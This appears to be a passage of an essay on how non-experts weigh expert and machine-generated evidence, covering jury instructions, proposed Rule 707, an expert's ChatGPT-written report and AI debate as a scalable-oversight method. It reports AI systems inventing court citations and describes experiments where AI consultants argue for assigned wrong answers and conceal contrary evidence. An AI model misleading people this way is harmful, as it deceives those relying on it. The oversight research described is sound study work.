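Papailiou and colleagues suggest several reasons for the scepticism. The New Jersey instruction took about 15 minutes to read, compared with five for the standard one, and filled a large part of a short trial. It might have less effect in a trial lasting days. Jurors may also have wondered why the judge was spending so long on the weaknesses of eyewitnesses, and taken this as a hint not to believe the eyewitness in this case.

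Pawlenko and colleagues' slides covered similar material, but people saw them before reading the case, not as part of the trial. Participants who saw the slides convicted less often on the weak identification and more often on the strong one, which a general loss of trust can't explain. The participants were 293 students reading a short case description, so the result may not hold in a courtroom.

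In December 2025, Quigley-McBride, Kukucka and two colleagues reviewed the use of jury instructions in a *Brief of Amici Curiae* for the New Jersey Supreme Court. They conclude that instructions tend to make jurors sceptical of all the evidence the instructions cover. Citing a 2023 experiment, they see more promise in instructions that give reasons for their advice. But New Jersey's instructions already give some reasons, for instance that a line-up of similar faces forces witnesses to examine their memory, so giving reasons may not be enough.

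Even a purely sceptical jury may seem an improvement to someone who agrees with the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Papailiou and colleagues also propose that judges read only the warnings that apply to the case, leaving out the advice on line-ups, for example, if the police ran theirs properly. Verdicts would then follow the quality of the evidence more closely, but only because the judge had already assessed it.

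### Learned Hand's neutral expert

Learned Hand, who asked in 1901 how jurors could choose between two experts, proposed that a board of experts, or a single expert, called by neither side should tell the jury which general scientific propositions applied to the case. The jury would still decide the facts. This would spare jurors the choice that Brewer considers arbitrary, but somebody would still have to choose the expert. Saks (2023) points out that judges have the same difficulty as jurors in telling sound experts from unsound ones.

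US federal judges can appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Willging, 1986) describes the process. The judge first asks both sides for any reasons not to appoint an expert, and often invites them to suggest names. The judge can also get a list from a professional body and let each side strike some names off. The expert reports any findings to both sides, who can question the expert before the trial and in cross-examination in court. Both sides can still call their own experts. Under Rule 706, the two sides in most civil cases also share the cost of the court's expert, in proportions the judge decides.

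Judges seldom use their power to appoint experts. Willging's search of legal databases in 1985 found only 37 cases in which a federal court had appointed an expert or discussed doing so at length. Sidak, whom Judge Richard Posner had appointed to advise on damages, still described court-appointed experts as "rarely employed" in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (2013).

Willging lists several possible reasons. Lawyers may feel the judge is taking over their job or interfering with the right to a jury trial, and an extra expert takes time and money. Judges may doubt a truly neutral expert exists, or may not realise they need one until the trial has begun. In 1986, nobody had tested these explanations.

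Jurors may also simply believe whatever the court's expert tells them. One federal judge feared that this could turn trial by jury into "trial by witness". The drafters of Rule 706 acknowledged that such experts may acquire an undeserved "aura of infallibility", according to Understanding Evidence's *Court-Appointed Experts*, but they let the judge decide whether to tell the jury who appointed the expert. Massachusetts, however, forbids telling the jury (FindLaw's *Massachusetts Guide to Evidence*, 2025), and Tennessee generally doesn't let judges choose their own experts on questions for a jury (Tennessee Courts' *Rule 706*).

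Jurors are less likely to defer too much to a court-appointed expert if they don't know that the court appointed them. But this also removes most of the benefit, because jurors who don't know that an expert is neutral have no reason to prefer that expert to the two the parties hired. The court also needs a way to present the expert without revealing who appointed them.

There is little evidence on how far jurors defer to experts. Willging cites an experiment by Loftus (1980) in which participants read about a case involving an eyewitness. The conviction rate was 57.5% without expert evidence and 39% when participants also read a summary of a psychologist's testimony about the pitfalls of eyewitness identification. The testimony influenced the verdicts but did not determine them. Because the experiment did not compare a court's expert with a party's, it can't show how much the court's backing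 adds to an expert's influence.

Cutler, Dexter and Penrod made a more relevant comparison, which Papailiou and colleagues describe. An expert called by one side made mock jurors more sensitive to the quality of eyewitness evidence. A neutral expert, such as one appointed by the court, only made them more sceptical of it. Cutler and colleagues suggest that people examine a message more closely when they don't fully trust its source. Jurors who know that one side is paying an expert may think about whether the advice fits the case, whereas they may simply accept a neutral expert's warning and apply it to every witness. If so, the neutrality that Hand wanted makes jurors think less for themselves.

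This seems to conflict with Levett and Kovera's finding that a partisan expert only makes jurors sceptical, but the two kinds of expert had different tasks. An expert on eyewitnesses can tell jurors to check something simple, such as whether the officer knew who the suspect was, while jurors who hear one scientist criticise another's methods have to judge a technical dispute.

### Questioning experts together

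Some Australian courts have the opposing experts give evidence at the same time, which is called concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing". The experts usually meet first and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about. They then sit together in court, where the judge leads a discussion and each expert can respond to the other directly.

This has an advantage over cross-examination, because an expert can't easily dodge a question from a colleague who knows what a good answer would be. The joint statement also narrows the dispute, so the person deciding the case has fewer technical points to settle. Willging describes a modest American version in which a judge let both sides bring their own experts to the conference where the court instructed its expert.

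However, two experts trained in the same tradition may make the same mistake, and then nobody will point it out. A confident expert may also persuade more effectively than a more careful colleague. Courts use the procedure mainly in cases that a judge decides alone, so its reputation rests largely on the opinions of judges and lawyers, not on experiments with jurors.

### Likeability, experience and a satisfying explanation

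All these procedures put an expert or a judge in front of jurors, who may respond to the person as well as to the evidence. *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* (Younan and Martire, 2021) reports two studies in which a total of 456 people recommended either a death sentence or life in prison for a convicted murderer. A psychologist testified that the murderer was likely to be violent again.

In the high-quality version, the psychologist was a specialist with 14 years' experience who had interviewed the murderer for 15 hours and used a validated method. In the low-quality version, the psychologist had no training in assessing violence, had spent half an hour with him and had altered the method. The psychologist was also friendly and modest in some versions and arrogant and condescending in others.

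People found the better evidence more persuasive. They also found the unpleasant psychologist less persuasive, whether the evidence was good or bad. Being unpleasant did not have a similar effect on the sentences, which depended more on whether people thought the field was scientifically sound and the expert trustworthy and clear. However, the differences in quality were much easier to spot than a missing control group, and someone with no scientific training could recognise most of them.

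*Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018) describes research in which a forensic examiner's experience impressed mock jurors but did not seem to affect juries' verdicts. In another experiment from the same project, when the examiner conceded that the analysis might contain errors, jurors gave less weight to bite-mark evidence but found fingerprint analysis more credible. They probably trusted fingerprints already, and may have taken the concession as a sign of honesty.

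A good explanation may sway jurors more than a witness's experience or charm. In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) ran three experiments in which 1,853 mock jurors read testimony about DNA left by touching an object. How satisfying jurors found the explanation was the only consistent predictor of how expert the witness seemed, and jurors who saw the witness as more expert were more likely to reach the verdict the testimony supported. The witness's education and gender had no consistent effect on verdicts.

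Gittings and colleagues advise lawyers to choose experts who communicate well. But a lawyer with a weak case can follow the same advice, and a juror who lacks the knowledge to judge an explanation may be just as satisfied with a wrong one.

Jurors can still respond to the quality of the science when an expert says what an opinion is based on. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* (Denne, Stolzenberg and Neal, 2021), 270 adults read about three cases in which a child had withdrawn an allegation of abuse. In each case an expert explained why children sometimes do this. One relied on published research, another on a theory without adequate scientific support, and a third on clinical experience and intuition. Participants rated the research-based testimony as more scientific. Each expert stated the basis for the opinion, so participants didn't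 have to find a hidden flaw. They could also compare all three kinds of testimony, which a jury with a single expert can't do.

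## When the evidence is a machine's output

Jurors can give more weight to an expert who relies on research than to one who relies on intuition, as long as the expert says which it is. When a computer program produces the opinion, the only witness may be someone who doesn't know what it is based on. Suppose a police officer runs a blurred photograph through a facial recognition program and testifies that it picked out the defendant. The defence lawyer can ask the officer how he ran the program, but the officer doesn't know how it compares faces or how often it picks out the wrong person.

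### The gap in the rules

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert in a US federal court must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, is based on enough facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. If the expert used an AI system to reach a conclusion, the judge applies the same test to that use.

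The police officer is not an expert and offers no opinion. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that Rule 702 does not clearly apply to a witness who merely "pressed the button". It also may not apply when there is no witness. Rule 902(13) lets a party submit a computer's output with a written certificate, which establishes that the output is genuine but not that it is correct. A separate rule on authenticity mentions whether a process "produces an accurate result", but it sets a much lower standard than Rule 702.

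Hearsay law generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person said outside court, because the other side can't question that person. Furman's committee thinks it probably doesn't cover AI output, since the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A party whose expert would struggle under Rule 702 could therefore avoid that rule by calling the technician who ran the program instead.

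If a lawyer questioned a chatbot in court, its replies would be new text that might not describe how it reached its original conclusion. The chatbot might also be a different version from the one that produced the evidence.

### Proposed Rule 707

Furman chairs the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules. The committee chose to write a new rule instead of amending Rule 702 again because it had amended that rule in 2023 and thought a passage on machines would be too specific for a rule about experts in general. In May 2025, it approved a draft of Rule 707 for public comment. The Justice Department cast the only vote against, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*, and Furman was unsure whether the rule should ever take effect.

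The draft applied when a party offered "machine-generated" evidence without an expert, if the same conclusion would have counted as expert testimony from a person. Such evidence would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

By the deadline in February 2026, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Critics disagreed about what was wrong with it.

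Many thought "machine-generated" was too broad because, read literally, it could include faxes, emails and plain copies of a phone's contents. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

Others saw no need for a rule. One witness, whose testimony U.S. Courts (2026) published, searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no case in which anyone tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Justice Department told the committee that it would prefer to have no Rule 707, since judges can already demand an expert.

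Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders already see this kind of evidence. Her example was Cellebrite, a tool that copies the contents of phones. A simple copy may not need an expert, but if an AI tool then searches the copied messages for patterns or relationships between people, that is work an expert would do. The lack of published cases is weak evidence against her claim, because a judge has little reason to write about such evidence unless someone objects to it.

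The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, also objected to the rule in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026). It agreed with the aim of keeping unreliable AI evidence from juries but argued that the text would let more of it in, because a rule about AI evidence offered without experts would seem to invite parties to do without them. Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this". She has the stronger argument on the text, because the draft added a requirement and removed none. The rule could still have encouraged lawyers to offer AI evidence without an expert, which few of them had considered.

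On 7 May 2026, the committee discussed three possible redrafts. One required an expert to show the judge that the system was reliable. A stricter one also required an expert at the trial, so that the other side would have someone to cross-examine, but this would have made Rule 707 almost the same as Rule 702. Members preferred a compromise that ordinarily requires an expert but lets the judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

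| | Draft published in 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of evidence | "Machine-generated" | A product of "artificial intelligence" |
| Test | A reference to Rule 702 | The same four requirements, written out |
| Exceptions | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
| Expert | No explicit requirement | Ordinarily necessary, to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence |
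| Notice to the other side | Only in the explanatory note | A condition of using the evidence |

The committee decided to hear from technologists and practising lawyers at a symposium before sending the redraft out for comment. The symposium was scheduled for October in Boston (PolicyRisk, *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*). Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that speaks mainly for corporate defendants, wanted it to look beyond admissibility. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the group asked whether the other side can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial if no expert is there to answer questions. The redraft does not resolve this problem, because an expert might satisfy the judge before the trial and never appear in front of the jury.

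Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. Even before the symposium, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version of the rule more than three years away. Until then, the judge decides whether the police officer's evidence gets a reliability test.

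Rule 707 would have the judge remove some of the unreliable AI evidence before jurors saw it, but it would not make jurors better at judging such evidence. This could improve verdicts, but only if judges can tell which systems are reliable, and most judges are non-experts too.

### Validation tests instead of an expert

Some commenters on Rule 707 wanted to require an expert every time. Others argued that an expert isn't always needed, because unbiased validation tests, in which researchers run a system on cases with known answers, could show that it is reliable. They added that future systems might validate themselves, which would make an expert requirement outdated.

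The case for tests is strongest when nobody can explain how a system works. An expert can describe how developers trained a facial recognition program but may be unable to say why it matched two particular faces. A test measures the program's error rate directly. The committee accepts part of this argument in its note to the redraft. It says that a judge should usually exclude the output of a process nobody can explain, but that the party offering the output can overcome the problem with studies that show a low error rate and an expert's account of the training.

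The argument for calling an expert is that someone has to explain how the test results apply to the evidence in the case. Suppose a program makes no mistakes in 300 tests. If its true error rate were 1%, it would still pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the tests make an error rate much above 1% unlikely. But if only 50 of the tests used dim, grainy images like the one in the case, a program that got 6% of such images wrong would also pass all 50 about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). Jurors who heard only "no errors in 300 tests" would not know that the error rate for images like the one in the case could be that much higher.

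A test may also measure performance on the wrong task. A facial recognition program might wrongly match two different people in only one comparison out of 10,000. That error rate is impressive when police compare a suspect's photograph with a single image from a crime scene, but a search of a million photographs would produce about 100 false matches. Even if the culprit is in the database and the program finds him, he would be one of about 101 candidates. An expert could explain this quickly, but a lay witness with a validation report probably couldn't.

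### Bellin's hearsay proposal

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would not change the evidence rules for experts. He thinks the existing rules deal well enough with experts who use AI and with forgeries, but leave a gap for non-expert witnesses. He points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) carries the abstract of his forthcoming article.

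If a neighbour had reached that conclusion instead, the officer generally couldn't repeat it in court, because it would be hearsay. Bellin proposes to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts could still admit some of them, since hearsay law already has exceptions for statements judges have reason to trust. He finds this framework "surprisingly well-suited" to AI.

The proposal has practical advantages. Judges and lawyers apply hearsay law every day, and the police officer's testimony would start out inadmissible, so no one would need to argue over whether it resembles expert evidence. Rule 807, an existing hearsay exception, already requires that a statement be trustworthy and that the other side receive notice, much as the redraft of Rule 707 does.

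But many hearsay exceptions depend on assumptions about people. For instance, courts admit what someone shouts in the shock of an accident because a shocked person has little time to invent a story. That reasoning doesn't apply to a program, so judges would have to work out which exceptions make sense for one. The exception for routine business records is especially worrying, because a company might run a poor program every day and keep careful records of its output without the output being any more accurate. Bellin's approach would settle who has to justify the evidence, but judges would still need a way to find out whether the program was right.

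### What can stand in for questions to a machine

The committee's note suggests several things that judges should look at. These serve as substitutes for cross-examination, and they reveal different faults.

| Substitute | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Validation study | Frequent errors in similar cases | A rare error in this case, or errors on inputs that the study left out |
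| Access to the system and its records | Unsuitable training data, altered settings, deleted records | Flaws that the records don't show and nobody thinks to test for |
| Reruns with changed inputs | Output that depends on irrelevant details or ignores relevant ones | An error that stays the same every time |
| Expert for the other side | Misuse of the system, or conclusions that go beyond its output | Anything the expert has no access to |

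A validation study is most useful when people independent of the developer carry it out, because a developer can choose easy tests or leave out bad results. Goldman's point about interests applies here too. One question in the note is therefore whether independent evaluators and the other side can get access to the system, for example through research licences. Another is whether the training data represent the population involved in the case, since a program trained mostly on young adults' faces may do worse on an elderly defendant.

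Access also lets the other side see what the system recorded, what it deleted and whether anyone can reproduce the result. If someone runs the program again on the same photograph and gets a different match, they have found a fault that a jury can easily understand. Getting the same match again shows only that the program is consistent, and the match could still be wrong.

Changing the input is closer to real cross-examination. A lawyer might ask a forensic dentist whether knowing about a confession affected his opinion, and the dentist may not know. A program is easier to test in this respect, because an expert can add or remove the information and see whether the output changes. If the expert deletes a sentence about the police's favourite suspect from a case file and a chatbot then names a different culprit, its first answer depended on that sentence. The expert can run hundreds of such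 comparisons, which no human witness could go through without remembering earlier answers.

The note compares this to the way lawyers can challenge hearsay by pointing out that the absent speaker said something different on another occasion. Jurors need no specialist knowledge to recognise such contradictions, so these are among the few faults they can judge for themselves.

An opposing expert can put these findings together and explain them, but many defendants can't pay for one. In the experiments with human experts, a second expert tended to make jurors doubt all the experts. The opposing expert who did help jurors recognise a flawed study used a visual demonstration to explain it. A rerun in front of the jury might help similarly, but this is a guess from a different kind of evidence.

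### How jurors weigh an algorithm's conclusion

All of these substitutes depend on jurors responding to what they reveal. Rogers and VanderPlas (2024), in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, studied how people react when a firearms expert uses an algorithm to compare bullets. Participants read testimony with or without the algorithm, then rated the evidence and the witness. They overwhelmingly gave high ratings for reliability, credibility and scientific quality, whichever version they had read.

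Nearly everyone was near the top of the scale, so the experiment had little chance of detecting any effect of the algorithm. It does suggest that people start out trusting such testimony a great deal. The experiment varied whether the expert used an algorithm but not how good the algorithm was, so it can't show whether jurors would trust a poor one less.

Lawyers may also find it harder to discredit an algorithm's output as subjective than a person's testimony. In Thompson and Scurich's study, jurors found a forensic dentist less credible once he admitted that his interpretation was subjective. A lawyer can't question a bullet-matching program to get the same admission, even though the people who built it made subjective choices, such as how similar two bullets must be for it to report a match.

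In its note, the committee recognises that the lack of cross-examination is a concern. It suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence is subject to error, and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. This is a general warning that applies to every machine. Even the far more specific New Jersey eyewitness instruction only made jurors more sceptical, so this one would probably lead them to believe both good and bad programs less. A sentence such as "nobody has tested this program on images taken at night" would give them a reason to distrust a particular piece of evidence, but someone would first have to discover that the testing had not been done.

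### The expert who used ChatGPT

A 2026 trial in Houston showed what lawyers can discover when they have the records. In January 2020, an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory killed three people. Federal investigators found that flammable gas had leaked from a hose. Survivors sued the manufacturer 3M, alleging that it had not properly serviced the factory's gas detectors. 3M denies this.

3M hired an engineer as an expert witness and paid him $90,000 for a 30-page report, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). During his deposition, the questioning under oath before a trial, one of the survivors' lawyers noticed a five-page document called a "citation overlay" that looked like AI output. The lawyers stopped for three hours while the engineer collected his ChatGPT logs, which came to 350 pages.

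The prompts were more damaging than the overlay. Koebler (2026) reports in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* that the engineer had asked ChatGPT for an "exceptional expert witness report" that would show 3M to be "0% at fault". He had also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

3M tried to have its own expert disqualified, and the survivors' lawyers then called him as a witness. He admitted that ChatGPT had produced most of the report but stood by his credentials, according to Irish Legal News' *Expert witness' exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use*. The survivors' side put the share at more than 80%, CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports. The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors, according to Arnold & Itkin's *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding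 Explosion* (2026), a press release from a law firm on the winning side.

Goldman's ratio for the weight of an expert's opinion explains why the prompt mattered so much. A chatbot told to show that 3M was blameless will probably argue this whether or not it is true. The ratio is then close to 1, and the report's conclusion carries almost no weight, however good its arguments look. Anyone can understand this without knowing how gas detectors work. A report that an expert wrote by hand to please a client would deserve just as little weight, but the expert would be unlikely to leave a written record of that aim.

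The logs did not show that the report was wrong, because a biased process can produce a correct conclusion. Jurors still needed other evidence to decide whether 3M had serviced the detectors properly. It's also impossible to tell how much the logs influenced them. Plagiarism Today mentions two similar verdicts that found 3M partly responsible, so this jury might have reached the same result without hearing about ChatGPT.

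The discovery depended on advantages that most people who check AI answers don't have. A lawyer with a strong interest in finding faults recognised the style of one document, he had a legal way to demand the logs, and the engineer still had them. In another case, the expert's team had no complete record to hand over. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled that the team's prompts for choosing which documents the expert would review were part of the basis for her opinions. If other judges follow this ruling, lawyers will be able to see how AI narrowed an expert's evidence, as well as how it helped write the conclusions.

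Rule 702 doesn't always keep out an expert who has used AI carelessly. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes a decision about an expert whose report cited nonexistent sources because he had not properly checked an AI tool's output. The judge declined to exclude his opinions, since reliable scientific methods otherwise supported them, and left the defence to raise the invented sources in cross-examination. That is reasonable if the rest of the work is sound, but jurors would then have to decide whether his carelessness about sources is a reason to doubt his science.

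### Invented citations as a test of checking

Court filings provide a test of how well people check AI output outside the laboratory. An AI system sometimes invents a court decision, with names and a date, and a lawyer or someone representing themselves cites it in a filing. The opposing lawyer and the judge then have a chance to notice. Anyone reading the filing can look up whether the case exists, so a lack of expertise is less of an obstacle here than with most claims.

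The public database that Blanchard and colleagues cite, which had 1,434 cases by May 2026, covers both lawyers and people who represent themselves. Even if people without lawyers made up a large share of the cases, that would not show that they check less carefully, because they might use AI more often, or opponents and judges might examine their filings more closely. To compare the two groups, a researcher would need to know how many AI-assisted filings each produced and how many invented citations each removed before filing.

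Judges catch some of these errors, and Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) describes judges as becoming "AI firewalls". In one insurance dispute, a federal judge found that three filings by the same lawyer contained fictitious citations and misstated what courts had decided. The judge barred him from representing his clients in the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

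But judges also miss these mistakes, and sometimes add their own. According to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out made-up quotations, misstated outcomes and allegations that nobody had made. A Georgia appeal court overturned a divorce decree after finding that the trial judge's order relied on invented cases. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that the New Jersey judge, Julien Neals, blamed an intern's use of generative AI and banned the technology from his chambers. All three judges, though experts in law, missed the mistakes, and in two of the cases litigants with something to lose caught them.

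Misstated outcomes are harder to catch than invented cases. Anyone who searches for a case that doesn't exist will find nothing, but a real case with a false summary passes that check. To catch the false summary, the reader has to read and understand the decision, which is harder without legal training. A database of faulty citations that people have caught will therefore overrepresent the errors that are easy to catch.

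Nobody can count the invented citations that got past everyone, because an error enters the record only when someone notices it. In principle, researchers could estimate the number from how much two independent checkers overlap. Suppose opposing lawyers would catch 60 invented citations in a set of filings, judges would catch 50, and 30 of these are the same. Judges caught half of the lawyers' 60, so if they catch the same share of all invented citations, the total is

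60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together, the two groups found 80, so 20 got through. Ordinary court records don't allow this calculation, because once the opposing lawyer has pointed out an invented case, nobody can tell whether the judge would have found it alone. The two checks are also not really independent, because a citation that looks ordinary enough to get past the opposing lawyer is more likely to get past the judge too. The true number missed would therefore probably be higher than the estimate.

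## Having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a lay judge

Opposing lawyers catch some invented citations because they read a filing looking for weaknesses. Someone using a chatbot alone has no such opponent. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using a second AI system as the opponent, in a procedure they called debate.

### How debate works

A debate has four steps:

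1. Researchers choose a question with two candidate answers, one right and one wrong.
2. They assign one answer to each of two AI systems, usually copies of the same model.
3. Over several rounds, each system argues for its own answer and attacks the other's.
4. A judge who can't settle the question directly reads the exchange and picks an answer.

The judge can be a person or a weaker AI system. A human judge's role is closer to a juror's than to a courtroom judge's.

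Irving and colleagues expected a lie to be easier to attack than to defend, because a system defending a false answer has to keep its whole story consistent, while its opponent only has to expose one flaw. If they are right, developers could train AI systems by rewarding them for winning debates, even on subjects the judge doesn't understand. Like Goldman's novice listening to two experts, the judge could watch how well each system answers the other.

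For a debate to help, the judge has to recognise a flaw once the opposing system points it out. Suppose one system tells a tenant that her landlord may keep the deposit, and the other quotes a clause in her lease that forbids it. She can read the clause and decide. But if the systems disagree about how courts interpret the clause, the debate may not help her.

In a debate, the judge has to accept one answer and reject the other, so she can't score better just by becoming more sceptical of everything.

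Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask it questions. Consultancy resembles ordinary chatbot use, in which no second system argues the other side. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the consultant mentions no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

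Consultancy is a fairly weak baseline for debate. In most experiments the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, which is far more often than a good chatbot is wrong on ordinary questions. Debate could therefore lead judges to the right answer more often than consultancy does, but less often than if they simply believed a good chatbot.

### The experiments of 2022 to 2024

Parrish and colleagues ran the first tests in 2022, using hard questions about long texts, and found that debates of one or two turns did not make people more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate did better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues also found gains with a hidden text, and their human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Those judges got debates wrong mostly because the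 honest debater had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

Debate has an advantage when the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, because an honest quotation gives the judge a missing fact that the judge can understand. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested tasks without such a text, using AI systems as judges. On those tasks, the judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone.

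### People with opinions about COVID-19

The judges in these early experiments had little reason to favour either answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose judges with reason to favour one. They screened 650 people and selected 68, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

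Judges first said whether a claim was true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then went through three rounds of either debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite. The judges could ask questions in both formats. Afterwards they judged the claim again. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
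|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points each. The paper's abstract gives 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, but these figures are debate's leads over consultancy at the end of the sessions. About half of the 15.2-point lead is there because consultancy made mainstream judges worse. The 4.7-point lead could be due to chance, and more than half of it existed before the sessions began.

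Among mainstream judges, debate helped mainly because the opponent kept them from being talked out of right answers. These judges switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions under both debate and consultancy. But they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions.

Judges' confidence was also more realistic after a debate than after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim was true, 0 if false), so lower is better. Always answering "50%" scores 0.25. Judges did only slightly better than that after a debate (0.231) and clearly worse after a consultancy (0.335). They were overconfident after both, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence.

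The results for unsure judges are the most relevant to non-experts. When judges' initial confidence was 40 or lower, they were right after 76.7% of debates and 56.4% of consultancies. These results look encouraging but are tentative, because the published percentages imply only 30 debates and 55 consultancies in this group.

### Unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, lab-grown embryo models and exascale computing, that are less familiar to most people than COVID-19. They analysed the responses of 507 people in five experiments.

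Each participant first chose between two general statements, for instance that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements on the same topic and rated their confidence. In this example, the specific statements were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. Participants next read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

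Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again. Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Confidence rose in both groups, from 58 to 68 after debate and from 57 to 73 after consultancy. If these ratings are read as probabilities, overconfidence fell from 17 points to 10 with debate but rose from 6 to 25 with consultancy. Across the debate and deliberation experiments, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more after reading the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants.

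### How much better the judges became

The two studies can be compared by treating a change of mind as a rejection of one's first answer. A good procedure makes people abandon wrong first answers and keep right ones. The published figures imply the following rates:

| Study | Procedure | Wrong first answers abandoned | Right first answers abandoned | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 45% | 15% | 0.90 |
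| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 46% | 31% | 0.39 |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 35% | 11% | 0.87 |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 41% | 44% | −0.07 |

A d′ of about 0.9 is well above the 0.3 found repeatedly when people judged a single AI system's answers. Some of that sensitivity probably reflects what people already knew, since those who start with the right answer may have good reasons to keep it. But the same prior knowledge could help in consultancy, where d′ was much lower. The agreement between two studies with different subjects, models and judges is the best evidence that debate improves sensitivity.

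The final accuracy in Carro and colleagues' study is less impressive. Of the 92 people, 53 ended with the right answer, and coin tosses would produce a result at least that far from half about one time in six. The group had started at 41%, below chance, because the false statements were designed to be plausible and about half the participants held the false general belief. The researchers aimed for an even split and removed surplus responses at random where necessary. If everyone had guessed again, accuracy would have risen to 50% on average. That can't explain the whole result, though, because 19 people moved from wrong to right and only four from right to wrong.

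Accuracy improved the most among people who began with the false general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%, though they were still wrong more often than right after reading the debate. Among those who began with the true belief, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%.

The comparison with consultancy is also a little uneven. Only 40% of the consultancy group held the false belief, and the group started ten points higher, which left less room to improve. Carro and colleagues report no direct test of whether people improved more with debate than with consultancy. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that a difference in improvement this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The difference of about nine points in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

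In another experiment, 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. After the debate about supersonic policy, for example, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first claim and 58.4% on the related one. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related claims, but 58.4% was not significantly above chance (the 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%).

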